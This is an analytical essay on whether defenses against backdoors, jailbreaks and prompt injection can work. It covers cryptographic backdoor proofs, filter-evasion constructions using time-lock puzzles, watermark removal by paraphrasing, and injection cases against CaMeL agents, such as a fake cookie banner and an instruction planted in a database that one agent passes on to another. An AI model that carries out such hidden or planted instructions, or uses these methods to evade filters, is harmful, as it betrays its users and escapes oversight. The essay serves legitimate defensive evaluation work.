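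"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can only send inputs to the model cannot find one that makes the altered version behave differently from the original. For certain simple types of model, the paper also proves that even an inspector who has the entire model and its training data cannot tell whether it contains a backdoor, because the attacker changed only the random numbers used in training. These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program, as much of modern cryptography does.

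The theorems are about *detecting* backdoors, so the bank may still have a defense. Goldwasser and colleagues called for research into ways of neutralizing backdoors without detecting them, and considered a few themselves. For example, the bank could supply the random numbers for the training, or add noise to each application before the model processes it. The noise works only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

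#### Removing what nobody can see

Two of the same researchers, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, later helped find another approach to defense. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds two numbers, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, you can choose a random number *u*, have the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the two results, which cancels out *u*. All three steps are correct more than half the time, so repeating this with many values of *u* and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right sum, even if nobody knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

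A similar method works on a suspect model if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input, meaning they change at a steady rate along any straight line. The bank picks two random applications that lie on a straight line with the real one, runs the model on both, and extends the line through the two results to estimate the answer for the real one. Even if the attacker chose the real application, they could not choose the random ones, so a model that is accurate on average, which the bank can check, will be wrong on few of them. Repeating the process and taking the median estimate removes the effect of occasional wrong answers.

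Goldwasser and colleagues make no assumption about how the attacker altered the model, but they make strong assumptions about the data. The correct answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or another suitably simple function, and the inputs must follow a known distribution. The basic linear method also magnifies errors. If each application consists of 100 numbers, the error in the method's answers can be up to 2,000 times the model's error on most applications. An LLM's correct answers are unlikely to fit such a simple function, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

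The 2022 theorems cover every efficient detector, but the 2024 method is not a detector, so both results can be true. Citing the earlier paper to show that nothing can be done about backdoors wrongly extends its theorems from methods that find a backdoor to methods that stop one.

#### The attacker's route matters too

Some attackers can plant a backdoor only by adding examples to a model's training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that these attackers cannot have the advantage that a secret key gives its holder in cryptography. Each backdoor has a rule that determines which inputs trigger it. If the rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples, training is itself a method for learning the rule from labeled examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the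 training and recover the rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

In Kaneko's tests on four LLMs, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. The backdoors from 2022 are not counterexamples, because they enter the model through the random numbers or directly through its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Kaneko's result also assumes that the defender has examples that trigger the backdoor, which a defender who has never seen it in use may not have.

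### Detecting text written by AI

A program that recognizes AI-written text can be a defense against plagiarism, spam and fake reviews. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on all such detectors. It depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between human and AI text, which is 0 if both sources produce every text with the same probability and 1 if no text could come from both. They measure a detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text. A detector that guesses scores 0.5. For every detector,

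AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula holds because the share of AI texts a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV, however the detector is adjusted. The AUROC is the area under a graph of the first share against the second, and the formula gives the area under the highest graph this limit allows.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives a related formula. If half of all texts come from AI, even the best possible detector must be wrong at least (1 − TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of AI and human text.

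| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 5% |
| 0.97 | 0.9995 | 1.5% |

The limit applies even to detectors that nobody has written yet, because it comes from the overlap between the texts the two sources produce, and no detector can recover information that a text does not contain.

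#### Is the distance really small?

The formula alone does not show that detection is hard, because TV must also be small. Sadasivan and colleagues argue separately that TV shrinks as models improve. They found this pattern in artificial data and in a simplified comparison of four versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They acknowledge that measuring the true distance between human and AI text is extremely difficult.

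However, in *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current LLMs whether a person or an AI had written each of about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of the entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. The gap between those rates cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the AI and human texts, so TV must be at least about 0.97 for these documents. The theorem is still true, but at that distance it allows almost perfect detection.

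That figure doesn't apply to all writing. In a smaller sample, the same model was right about the prose in 79% of documents that a person had conceived and an AI had written, rewritten or polished. Schnell points out that neither human nor AI writing has a single distribution. A schoolchild, a novelist and a scientist working in a second language write differently, and an AI's style depends on the model, the prompt and any later editing, so TV may be large for one pair of sources and small for another. An attacker can also try to reduce it. Sadasivan and colleagues had an AI repeatedly paraphrase text carrying a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern added by the model, and the share that a detector caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%.

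#### Looking at more than one text

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, start from the same limit but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They let the detector examine several texts from the same source, such as all the posts from one social media account. If TV is above zero for a single text, it approaches 1 as the number of independent texts grows. The number of texts needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², so halving the single-text TV requires about four times as many.

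Suppose AI and human posts differ only in how often they contain a certain phrase, which appears in 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts. TV is then 0.2, and a detector given one post is wrong at least 40% of the time. A detector given 100 posts from one account can check whether more than half contain the phrase, and is wrong about 2% of the time. In an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, giving a simple detector two texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

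Their result, as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes, assumes that the detector knows both distributions and has several independent samples, whereas a teacher may have one essay from a student whose usual style is unknown. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to texts that depend on one another, but the detector then needs more texts. Spammers could also limit the number of samples by posting only once from each account.

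Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers, because they describe different evidence. The limit for TV = 0.2 applies to every detector that sees a single text, but not to detectors that see a hundred. A definition of the defense set therefore has to state what information the defense receives as well as how it works. The single-text limit is the wrong one to cite for a social media company, which can read an account's whole history.

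### Filters that stand apart from the model

Many companies put a small filter that uses little compute in front of a large model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work. The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which takes little work to create but a long computation to solve.

The attack hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes many random choices of wording. The attacker encrypts the request, puts the decryption key in a puzzle, and uses the result in place of those random choices. Because the encrypted request looks random, the prompt looks like any other. The model works backward from the wording to the hidden choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the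 model does not run long enough to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem has these conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe.
- The filter has much less computing time than the model.
- The filter cannot see the model's internal workings while it is in use.
- There are many different innocent prompts, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
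- The model is one that Ball and colleagues designed to find and obey hidden requests.

The last condition limits the theorem most. Ball and colleagues proved that there are models no fast filter can protect, not that every model is one of them, and they concede that the model they constructed may behave in a contrived way. Their conclusion that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals" is true of guarantees for all possible models, but it does not show that a filter will fail on a particular email assistant.

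They reply that people cannot yet read the inner workings of an LLM well enough to rule out such behavior, and that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks. In 2016, a thief exploited such a weakness to take more than $60 million from a program on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. LLMs already have a simpler version of this problem. In tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, the model could read coded requests better than its guardrail. That supports the general worry about weak filters, but those codes were easy to undo, and a developer could have the guardrail decode messages first.

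In one variant, Ball and colleagues prove that even filters with far more computing time fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, but then the model is actively helping the attacker. Another variant covers filters on the model's output, including filters more powerful than the model. In that proof, whether an output is harmful depends on a puzzle hidden inside it, which no efficient filter can solve. Such an output might resemble a long business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain customers, but not a reply containing a known password, which a simple program can recognize.

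The main theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a developer who had one could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would also have to make sure the filter itself was safe. These are reasons to doubt that such a filter is worthwhile, but they don't prove it would fail. The theorem also doesn't cover monitors that read the model's internal activity, which might detect the hidden request once the model has decrypted it, or limits on what the model can do, such as taking away its permission to send email.

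## Refuting the claim by showing that one defense works

None of these theorems covers every defense a developer could build, so a single working defense would still refute the claim that all defenses fail. For this purpose, a defense works if an attacker with the stated knowledge and access uses the whole budget and stays below the stated success rate, while the system stays above its utility floor. Evidence of this comes in three grades.

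| Evidence | What it supports | How the defense could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from a fixed list all fail | The defense stops attacks already in circulation | An attacker adapts to it |
| Outsiders adapt their attacks to the defense and fail | Skilled people could not break it within that budget | Someone finds a better attack or has a larger budget |
| Someone proves that attacks of a stated kind cannot succeed | No attack of that kind will work, however clever | The real system breaks an assumption, or the attacker does a different kind of harm |

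The second row requires testing by outsiders because developers tend to test for the weaknesses they thought of while building the defense. This grade of evidence is enough to refute a claim that attackers *will* find a successful attack, but refuting a claim that one exists requires a proof.

### An output filter that leaked nothing

The output filter that Deep and colleagues tested in April 2026, which blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, looks like a counterexample. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. (The paper credits the 15,000 to six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. The filter worked alone in three of those runs and as part of a stack in the other three.)

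If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate per attempt below 3/15,000, or 0.02%, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.02%, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts still has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

A run of failures is weak evidence about what a longer attack would do, because the chance of success can also change during an attack. Against the defenses that eventually failed, Deep and colleagues saw long stretches with almost no progress and then a sudden breakthrough. One of those defenses puts the security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt. On a scale where 1 means complete disclosure, its worst leak scored 0.05 after 25 rounds and 0.95 by round 277.

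The larger problem is that the filter and the scoring program looked for the same exact text, so the scorer could hardly ever find a leak that the filter had missed. The researchers could have predicted the result of zero leaks before the first attack, and even 15 million attempts would have added almost no evidence.

Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret would escape both programs, and they suggest adding a checker that judges meaning. A filter that searches replies for the secret also cannot stop other attacks they describe, which gained information without the model stating a secret, by observing how its refusals changed from one question to the next.

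The SaTML contest, in which attackers got past filters of this kind, used a better measure. Attackers had to submit the secret itself, so a disguised leak counted once someone decoded it. Repeating the filter study with that rule would be informative whatever the result.

The study supports only a narrow conclusion, that a simple program can stop a chatbot from repeating a known string word for word. It doesn't refute the claim that every defense fails to keep a secret. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of the prompt and letting a separate program use them. This defense is stronger because the model has no password to reveal. It therefore doesn't need 15,000 test attacks to support it, though the separate program needs its own protection.

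### How far a clean result can shift belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much to learn from a test in which nothing went wrong. Applied to a defense, the method compares the possibility that it is bad and lets through a share *p*<sub>bad</sub> of attacks with the possibility that it is good and lets through a smaller share *p*<sub>good</sub>.

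Suppose a bad defense lets through one attack in 1,000 and a good one half as many, and a tester tries 520 attacks, the number of prompts in a widely used test called AdvBench. The bad defense has a 59% chance of stopping all 520, and the good one has a 77% chance. A clean result is only slightly more likely from the good defense, so it does little to tell them apart. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

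Λ = [ (1 − *p*<sub>bad</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>good</sub>) ]<sup>*n*</sup>

Here *n* is the number of independent attacks. After the clean result, the odds that the defense is bad equal the prior odds times Λ. If Λ is 1, the test provided no evidence about the defense. The last column of the table assumes even prior odds.

| Bad rate | Good rate | Λ after 520 clean attempts | Probability that the defense is bad |
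|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

The same clean result is good evidence in the first row and almost useless in the last. Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given budget. Suppose testers can afford 100,000 independent attempts and want a clean result to at least halve the odds that the defense is bad. If a good defense lets through half as many attacks as a bad one, a clean result cannot shift the odds that far when the bad defense lets through fewer than about 1.4 attacks in 100,000. Reanalyzing the same results will not help, but a more sensitive judge might, because it would detect harmful replies that the first judge missed and so raise the rates that the test has to tell apart.

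How small Λ should be depends on the cost of each mistake. If trusting a bad defense would cost a bank 100 times as much as rejecting a good one, and the bank initially thinks the defense is equally likely to be good or bad, Λ has to fall to 0.01. To meet that threshold, the bank would need 915 failed attacks in a row to distinguish an attack success rate of 1% from 0.5%, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

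One successful attack in many attempts can be evidence for the defense. In 520 attempts, a defense with a 1% failure rate would let through about five attacks on average, and one with a 0.5% rate would let through two or three. If only one gets through, the lower rate is more likely. This doesn't help someone who needs a perfect defense, but it matters when the claim defines defeat by a failure rate.

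#### A test has to separate good from bad

The formula also works for whole attack campaigns. The two rates then become the chances that a campaign breaks a bad defense and a good one. If these are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign makes Λ equal to 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. With fixed prompts and the rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a tester would need about 4,400 clean attempts to reach the same Λ.

If an attack campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against a weak defense and an 85% chance against a strong one, five failed campaigns shift the odds less than the single failure in the earlier example. If both chances are 90%, a failed campaign gives no evidence about which kind of defense it faced. Readers therefore need to know how often the attack succeeds against strong defenses as well as weak ones.

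Users of the output filter worry that it lets encoded secrets through. The filter was almost certain to pass the test whether or not it had this weakness, so Λ is about 1 and the odds stay about the same.

Kaur also warns against counting each attempt in an adaptive campaign as an independent trial, because each attempt depends on the replies to earlier ones. By that rule, the filter faced three trials rather than 15,000. Even if every attempt was scored correctly, three failed campaigns would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with such campaigns beating the defense 63% of the time.

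#### Testing against a threshold

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026) treats the same problem as a one-sided test. The tester first chooses the highest acceptable rate, then checks whether the results show that the true rate is lower. The paper is about dangerous abilities of AI models, but the same reasoning applies to an attacker's ability to beat a defense.

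For a threshold of 0.1% and a 5% risk of error, a tester needs 2,995 independent attempts with no success. Allowing for one success raises this to about 4,740 attempts. The tester has to choose the plan before testing, because a tester who keeps going after each success until the total looks good enough will approve too many bad defenses.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, in which the tester checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it favors one side strongly enough. This test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. They applied their methods to published evaluations that had reported no dangerous capability, and found that several well-known ones were too small for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

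### Planting a weakness to test the attack

To use Kaur's formula, a tester has to know how often the attack would break a bad defense. One way to find out is to build a bad defense on purpose. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, did this for image classifiers, where the attacker may change each pixel value by up to a fixed amount. Their test has four steps:

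1. Take the defended classifier and keep all of it except the last layer, which chooses the label.
2. Make many altered copies of one picture, some changed by less than the limit and some by the full amount.
3. Train a new last layer to give those two groups different labels. At least one permitted change is now certain to alter the label of the original picture.
4. Run the original attack on this modified classifier.

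An attack that can't find a known weakness is too weak for its failure to count as evidence that a defense works.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of thirteen defenses, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses. For one of the remaining two, the original attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. The developers had reported that their classifier labeled about 60% of pictures correctly under attack, but the figure was at most 1% after Zimmermann and colleagues fixed an error in the evaluation code and ran the attack for longer. For the other defense, which tries to detect altered pictures, the figure fell from 99% to below 12%.

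An evaluation must pass this test before an attack's failure can be trusted, but passing is not enough, because two flawed evaluations also passed. In one, the developers aimed a sound attack at the wrong labels, a mistake the test can't catch. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random changes found it more than 75% of the time. Testers should therefore always compare the attack with random guessing.

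Failing the test also doesn't invalidate a successful attack. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defenses failed it too, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

Testers of an email assistant could similarly alter a copy of its filter to admit a certain kind of malicious message, then see whether the attackers find the gap within their budget. The planted gap should be about as hard to find as a real one, which is difficult to judge in advance. A much simpler check would have been enough for the output filter. The researchers could have given their scorer a reply containing an encoded secret and seen that it reported no leak.

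### Image classifiers as a partial success

Researchers have been attacking and defending image classifiers for longer than chatbots, and a few defenses have lasted. Adversarial training held up better than the seven defenses that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote that, among defenses without a mathematical guarantee, only adversarial training and its variants had withstood later attacks.

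This defense works only partly, since a classifier trained this way still mislabels many altered pictures. That is enough to refute the claim that no defense makes any difference for image classifiers, but it may still be true that none makes them reliable under attack.

*Randomized smoothing* gives a guarantee as well. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, lets the classifier label them all, and reports the most common label. A small change to the picture alters the mixture of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how large a change the vote can withstand. If the winning label gets a share *p* of the votes and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

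*R* = σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts the share into a distance on the bell curve, so a share of 90% gives 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

With σ = 0.25 and 90% of the votes, *R* is 0.32 for pixel values that run from 0 to 1. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If an attacker changes them all equally, the label is guaranteed to stay the same only when each change is less than about 0.006, or one and a half of the 255 steps of brightness. The program estimates *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

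For pictures with such a certificate, the guarantee refutes the claim that some tiny change will always fool the classifier. It doesn't cover an attacker who makes a larger change or puts a sticker on a road sign. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, certified classifiers in 2022 were still less robust than the best ones without a guarantee.

Neither kind of defense had been broken as of 2026, but new results warrant as much suspicion as ever. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defense that adds a spare label for each real one. During training, the classifier learns to give an attacked picture of a cat the spare cat label, which the program then translates back to "cat". AutoAttack, a collection of attacks that many researchers use as a standard, only tries to move the picture away from the real cat label, so the picture tends to end up with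 the spare one and the program still outputs "cat".

Under AutoAttack, the best version of this defense labeled 58.61% of pictures correctly. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that moves the picture away from both labels, which reduced the figure to 29.52%. If a defense is defeated when the classifier mislabels at least half of the pictures under attack, this one passed the standard test and failed the adapted one. AutoAttack is much stronger than most fixed tests, but developers can still build a defense that happens to suit it.

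### Protection built into the assistant's design

The best candidate for a counterexample in prompt injection is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It doesn't try to recognize attacks. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it divides the work:

- A planning LLM sees the user's request, but no emails, web pages or other untrusted text. It writes a short program for the task.
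- A second LLM reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program asks for. It cannot use any tools.
- An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
- Before each action, the interpreter checks those labels against security policies.

In one example, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the second LLM to find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a note about a meeting. If an attacker has planted instructions in the channel, the planning LLM never receives them, so the program still has the same three steps. The attacker can only make the second LLM return the wrong address. A policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients would stop the note from going to that address, but it would also block the note when there is no attack, because Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted messages.

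#### What it guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee *control-flow integrity*. The assistant can take only actions in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text may affect which branch the assistant follows, but it can't add a new one. This guarantee follows from the design, so it holds however persuasive the attacker is. The theorem about instructions and data sharing one representation doesn't apply, because CaMeL enforces the separation between them outside the model.

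#### What it costs

The planning LLM has to plan for everything the task will need before anyone has looked at the data. Unlike an ordinary assistant, a CaMeL assistant can't add a step when it finds an unexpected problem unless the plan already allows for it. The policies also cause failures.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL with two models on 16 banking tasks, three times each. With CaMeL's policies on, each model completed 18 of its 48 runs, about half as many as with the policies off. No attack succeeded in the completed runs with the policies on, but a few succeeded with the policies off.

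Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the defense without any policies, on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. It lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. Better planners may therefore reduce the loss further, though they wouldn't help with tasks that a policy forbids.

The defense also greatly reduces performance when an assistant has to use a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write all the branches in advance, such as what to do if a cookie banner appears. Their plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo's simpler tasks. With this approach, the assistant kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

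#### What it leaves open

Foerster and colleagues also found a way to attack such a plan without adding anything to it, which they call *branch steering*. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner. The plan included closing any cookie banner, so the assistant clicked the advertisement and went to a site the attacker controlled. Because the click was in the plan, it didn't violate control-flow integrity. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes checking the assistant's web requests against approved operations, but leaves open how to judge free-form content or effects hidden behind a valid request.

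A plan can also give an attacker control. One of the banking tasks was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the planning LLM sometimes wrote a program that could carry out whichever banking action the file named, so whoever wrote the file could choose the action.

Other gaps come from the implementation. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a marker to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the marker doesn't change, so CaMeL never labels it as secret, even though it reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't simply tell the planning LLM to write such a program, but a guarantee about secret data shouldn't depend on which programs the LLM writes.

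To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for AI agents and proved in Lean that, roughly, untrusted data can't affect anything the program treats as trusted, except by stopping the program from finishing. A program can override this by explicitly marking data as trusted. An assistant written in the language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

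Both successes were on a task where the user asked the assistant to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false bill. Without the override, the assistant would have refused to pay the false bill, but it would also have refused to pay the real one. Tracking where data came from can't show which bill is genuine. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's forged approvals pose the same problem. Garby and colleagues note that three other systems have failed on this kind of task, or on a closely related one where the scoring was at fault.

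#### Several assistants together

A guarantee for one assistant may not hold for a team of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, gave CaMeL to each of three cooperating agents. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. The first agent got the data from a second, which managed a database, and then told a third to send the summary. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database, and the first agent's message to the third included it. The third agent treated the message as a request from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

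The repaired version sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the repaired version.

These averages hide a result that Kaur's formula explains. With GPT-5.5, none of the 949 attacks succeeded even without CaMeL, so their failure against the repaired version doesn't show that the defense stopped any of them. With GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL, so the zero success rate against the repaired version is much better evidence that it works. The attacks came from AgentDojo, and their designers had not adapted them to CaMeL. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, observe that the strong results for several defenses of this type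 come from the same set of tests.

That matters less for the actions the guarantee covers, because adapting an attack's wording can't add a step to the plan. It matters a great deal for wrong addresses, false bills and fake cookie banners, which the guarantee doesn't protect against.

### When a partial defense is enough

Whether CaMeL refutes the claim that no defense works depends on how its supporters filled in the blanks.

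| Claim | Does CaMeL refute it? |
|---|---|
| Whatever the defense, text in an email can make an assistant take an action outside its plan | Yes, for a single assistant whose interpreter works as designed |
| Attackers will reach at least half of their goals against every defense that lets an assistant complete 20% of banking tasks | The evidence points that way, but the attackers did not adapt |
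| The same, for defenses that let it complete 90% of banking tasks | No, because CaMeL with its policies on completed only 37.5% of runs |
| Whatever the defense, untrusted text can sometimes cause harm | No |

A defense that stops only some attacks can still refute the claim, even if it is too unreliable for a bank to use alone. Whether it does depends on the success rate stated in the claim.

A defense may also be partial because it works only for some tasks. For example, a developer might remove an assistant's permission to send email. This defense refutes the claim if the published utility floor requires only summaries, but not if it requires sending email.

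A counterexample often leaves a narrower claim worth making. For example, CaMeL doesn't refute the claim that every defense fails if it relies on an LLM to tell instructions from data, because CaMeL doesn't rely on that. Supporters can reasonably retreat to this claim as long as they admit that the original was false, publish the new set of defenses it covers, and test it on defenses that weren't used to formulate it. Developers can also learn from the narrower claim where to look for a defense that might work, which the original concealed.

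## Measuring what it costs to break each defense

Success rates stop being useful when attackers have enough time to break everything. Suppose each attempt against one email assistant has a 10% chance of success, and each attempt against a better-defended one has a 1% chance. An attacker who can make 500 independent attempts at each goal will reach practically all goals against the first assistant and 99.3% against the second. The attacker needs about 10 attempts per success against the first and 100 against the second, but an equivalence test on the success rates after 500 attempts could easily lead researchers to conclude that the second assistant's defense is ineffective.

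This is a *ceiling effect*, in which results bunch together at the top of a scale and the differences between them no longer show. Testers can avoid it by recording how many attempts, hours or dollars an attacker needs to succeed for the first time.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

Researchers have measured this cost mostly for *universal jailbreaks*, which get a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests but don't necessarily work against every defense. An attacker who finds one can keep using it, so it is worth the effort of finding.

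In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The report also compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first one's protection against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. Breaking the second one's protection took over seven hours and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well.

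Every system was broken, but the second took about forty times as much work as the first. Only the first system was defeated if defeat means a universal jailbreak within an hour of expert work, but both were if the limit is ten hours.

The figure of forty is imprecise because it rests on only one measurement of each system. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in any minute of work, such times vary widely by chance. A measured ratio of 42 (seven hours to 10 minutes) would then be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. The second system was very probably harder to break, but how much harder is uncertain.

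The first system might also have lasted much longer if its developer had blocked the public attack. But the attackers had six more months of practice before they tried the second. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, AISI's Xander Davies says time to attack is a "pretty rough metric" and that attackers have become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress.

The time needed to break a defense also depends on what the attacker asks for. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. When anyone can download a model, an attacker can remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters around it with little effort.

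AISI attributes the improvement to developers' work on defenses rather than to more capable models. In data from a public contest, models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. This indirect evidence suggests that the extra hours came from the defenses.

### FAR.AI's price list

In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI estimated the dollar cost of universal jailbreaks. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, it tested four developers' flagship models on requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

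The researchers combined 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced attacker designed the other 500. The researchers first tried each attack on eight requests in each of the five domains. If it succeeded on at least half in a domain, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. They counted an attack as universal for that model and domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

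| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search | Estimated cost of the first, outside biology | The same, in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 | Over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
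| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The average cost per jailbreak is the total spent divided by the number found. An attacker needs only one, but many of those found were variations on the same idea, so the average understates how hard the first is to find. FAR.AI's estimate of the cost of the first jailbreak accounts for this and for the extra attempts needed to confirm that an attack is reliable.

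For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, the average cost is $24 and the estimated cost of the first jailbreak is $206. An attacker who skipped the cheap screening and tested every candidate in full would pay about $954. All three figures describe the same model in the same month, so a price means little unless the tester says how the attacker searches and what the price includes.

The last column shows that none of the 1,500 attacks was universal in biology, even against the two weaker models. The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is the average cost of a jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain. The technical results do not support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested.

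#### What "over $14,200" means

FAR.AI calculated the $14,200 figure using the rule of three, not by adding up its bills. It took the highest success rate that is still plausible after a search finds no jailbreaks, and worked out what finding one would cost at that rate. The figure is the same wherever the search found nothing, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

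It is also a lower limit on the average cost, not on what a particular attacker would pay. If the average were exactly $14,200 and every dollar spent had the same chance of producing a success, about 7% of attackers would find a jailbreak within their first $1,000. FAR.AI therefore overstates its result when it says, with 95% confidence, that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200.

#### What the search could have missed

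FAR.AI's largest omission was adaptive attacks. It considered them too expensive to run at this scale, but acknowledged that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said explicitly that this was not the hardest possible test.

The results for GPT-5.5, an older model, show how much this can matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain. But according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them. The comparison is imperfect, because the two groups may not have tested exactly the same safeguards.

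Even among fixed attacks, the search covered very little, because the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. If the 1,000 random attacks were a simple random sample, zero successes would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with about 300,000 working combinations.

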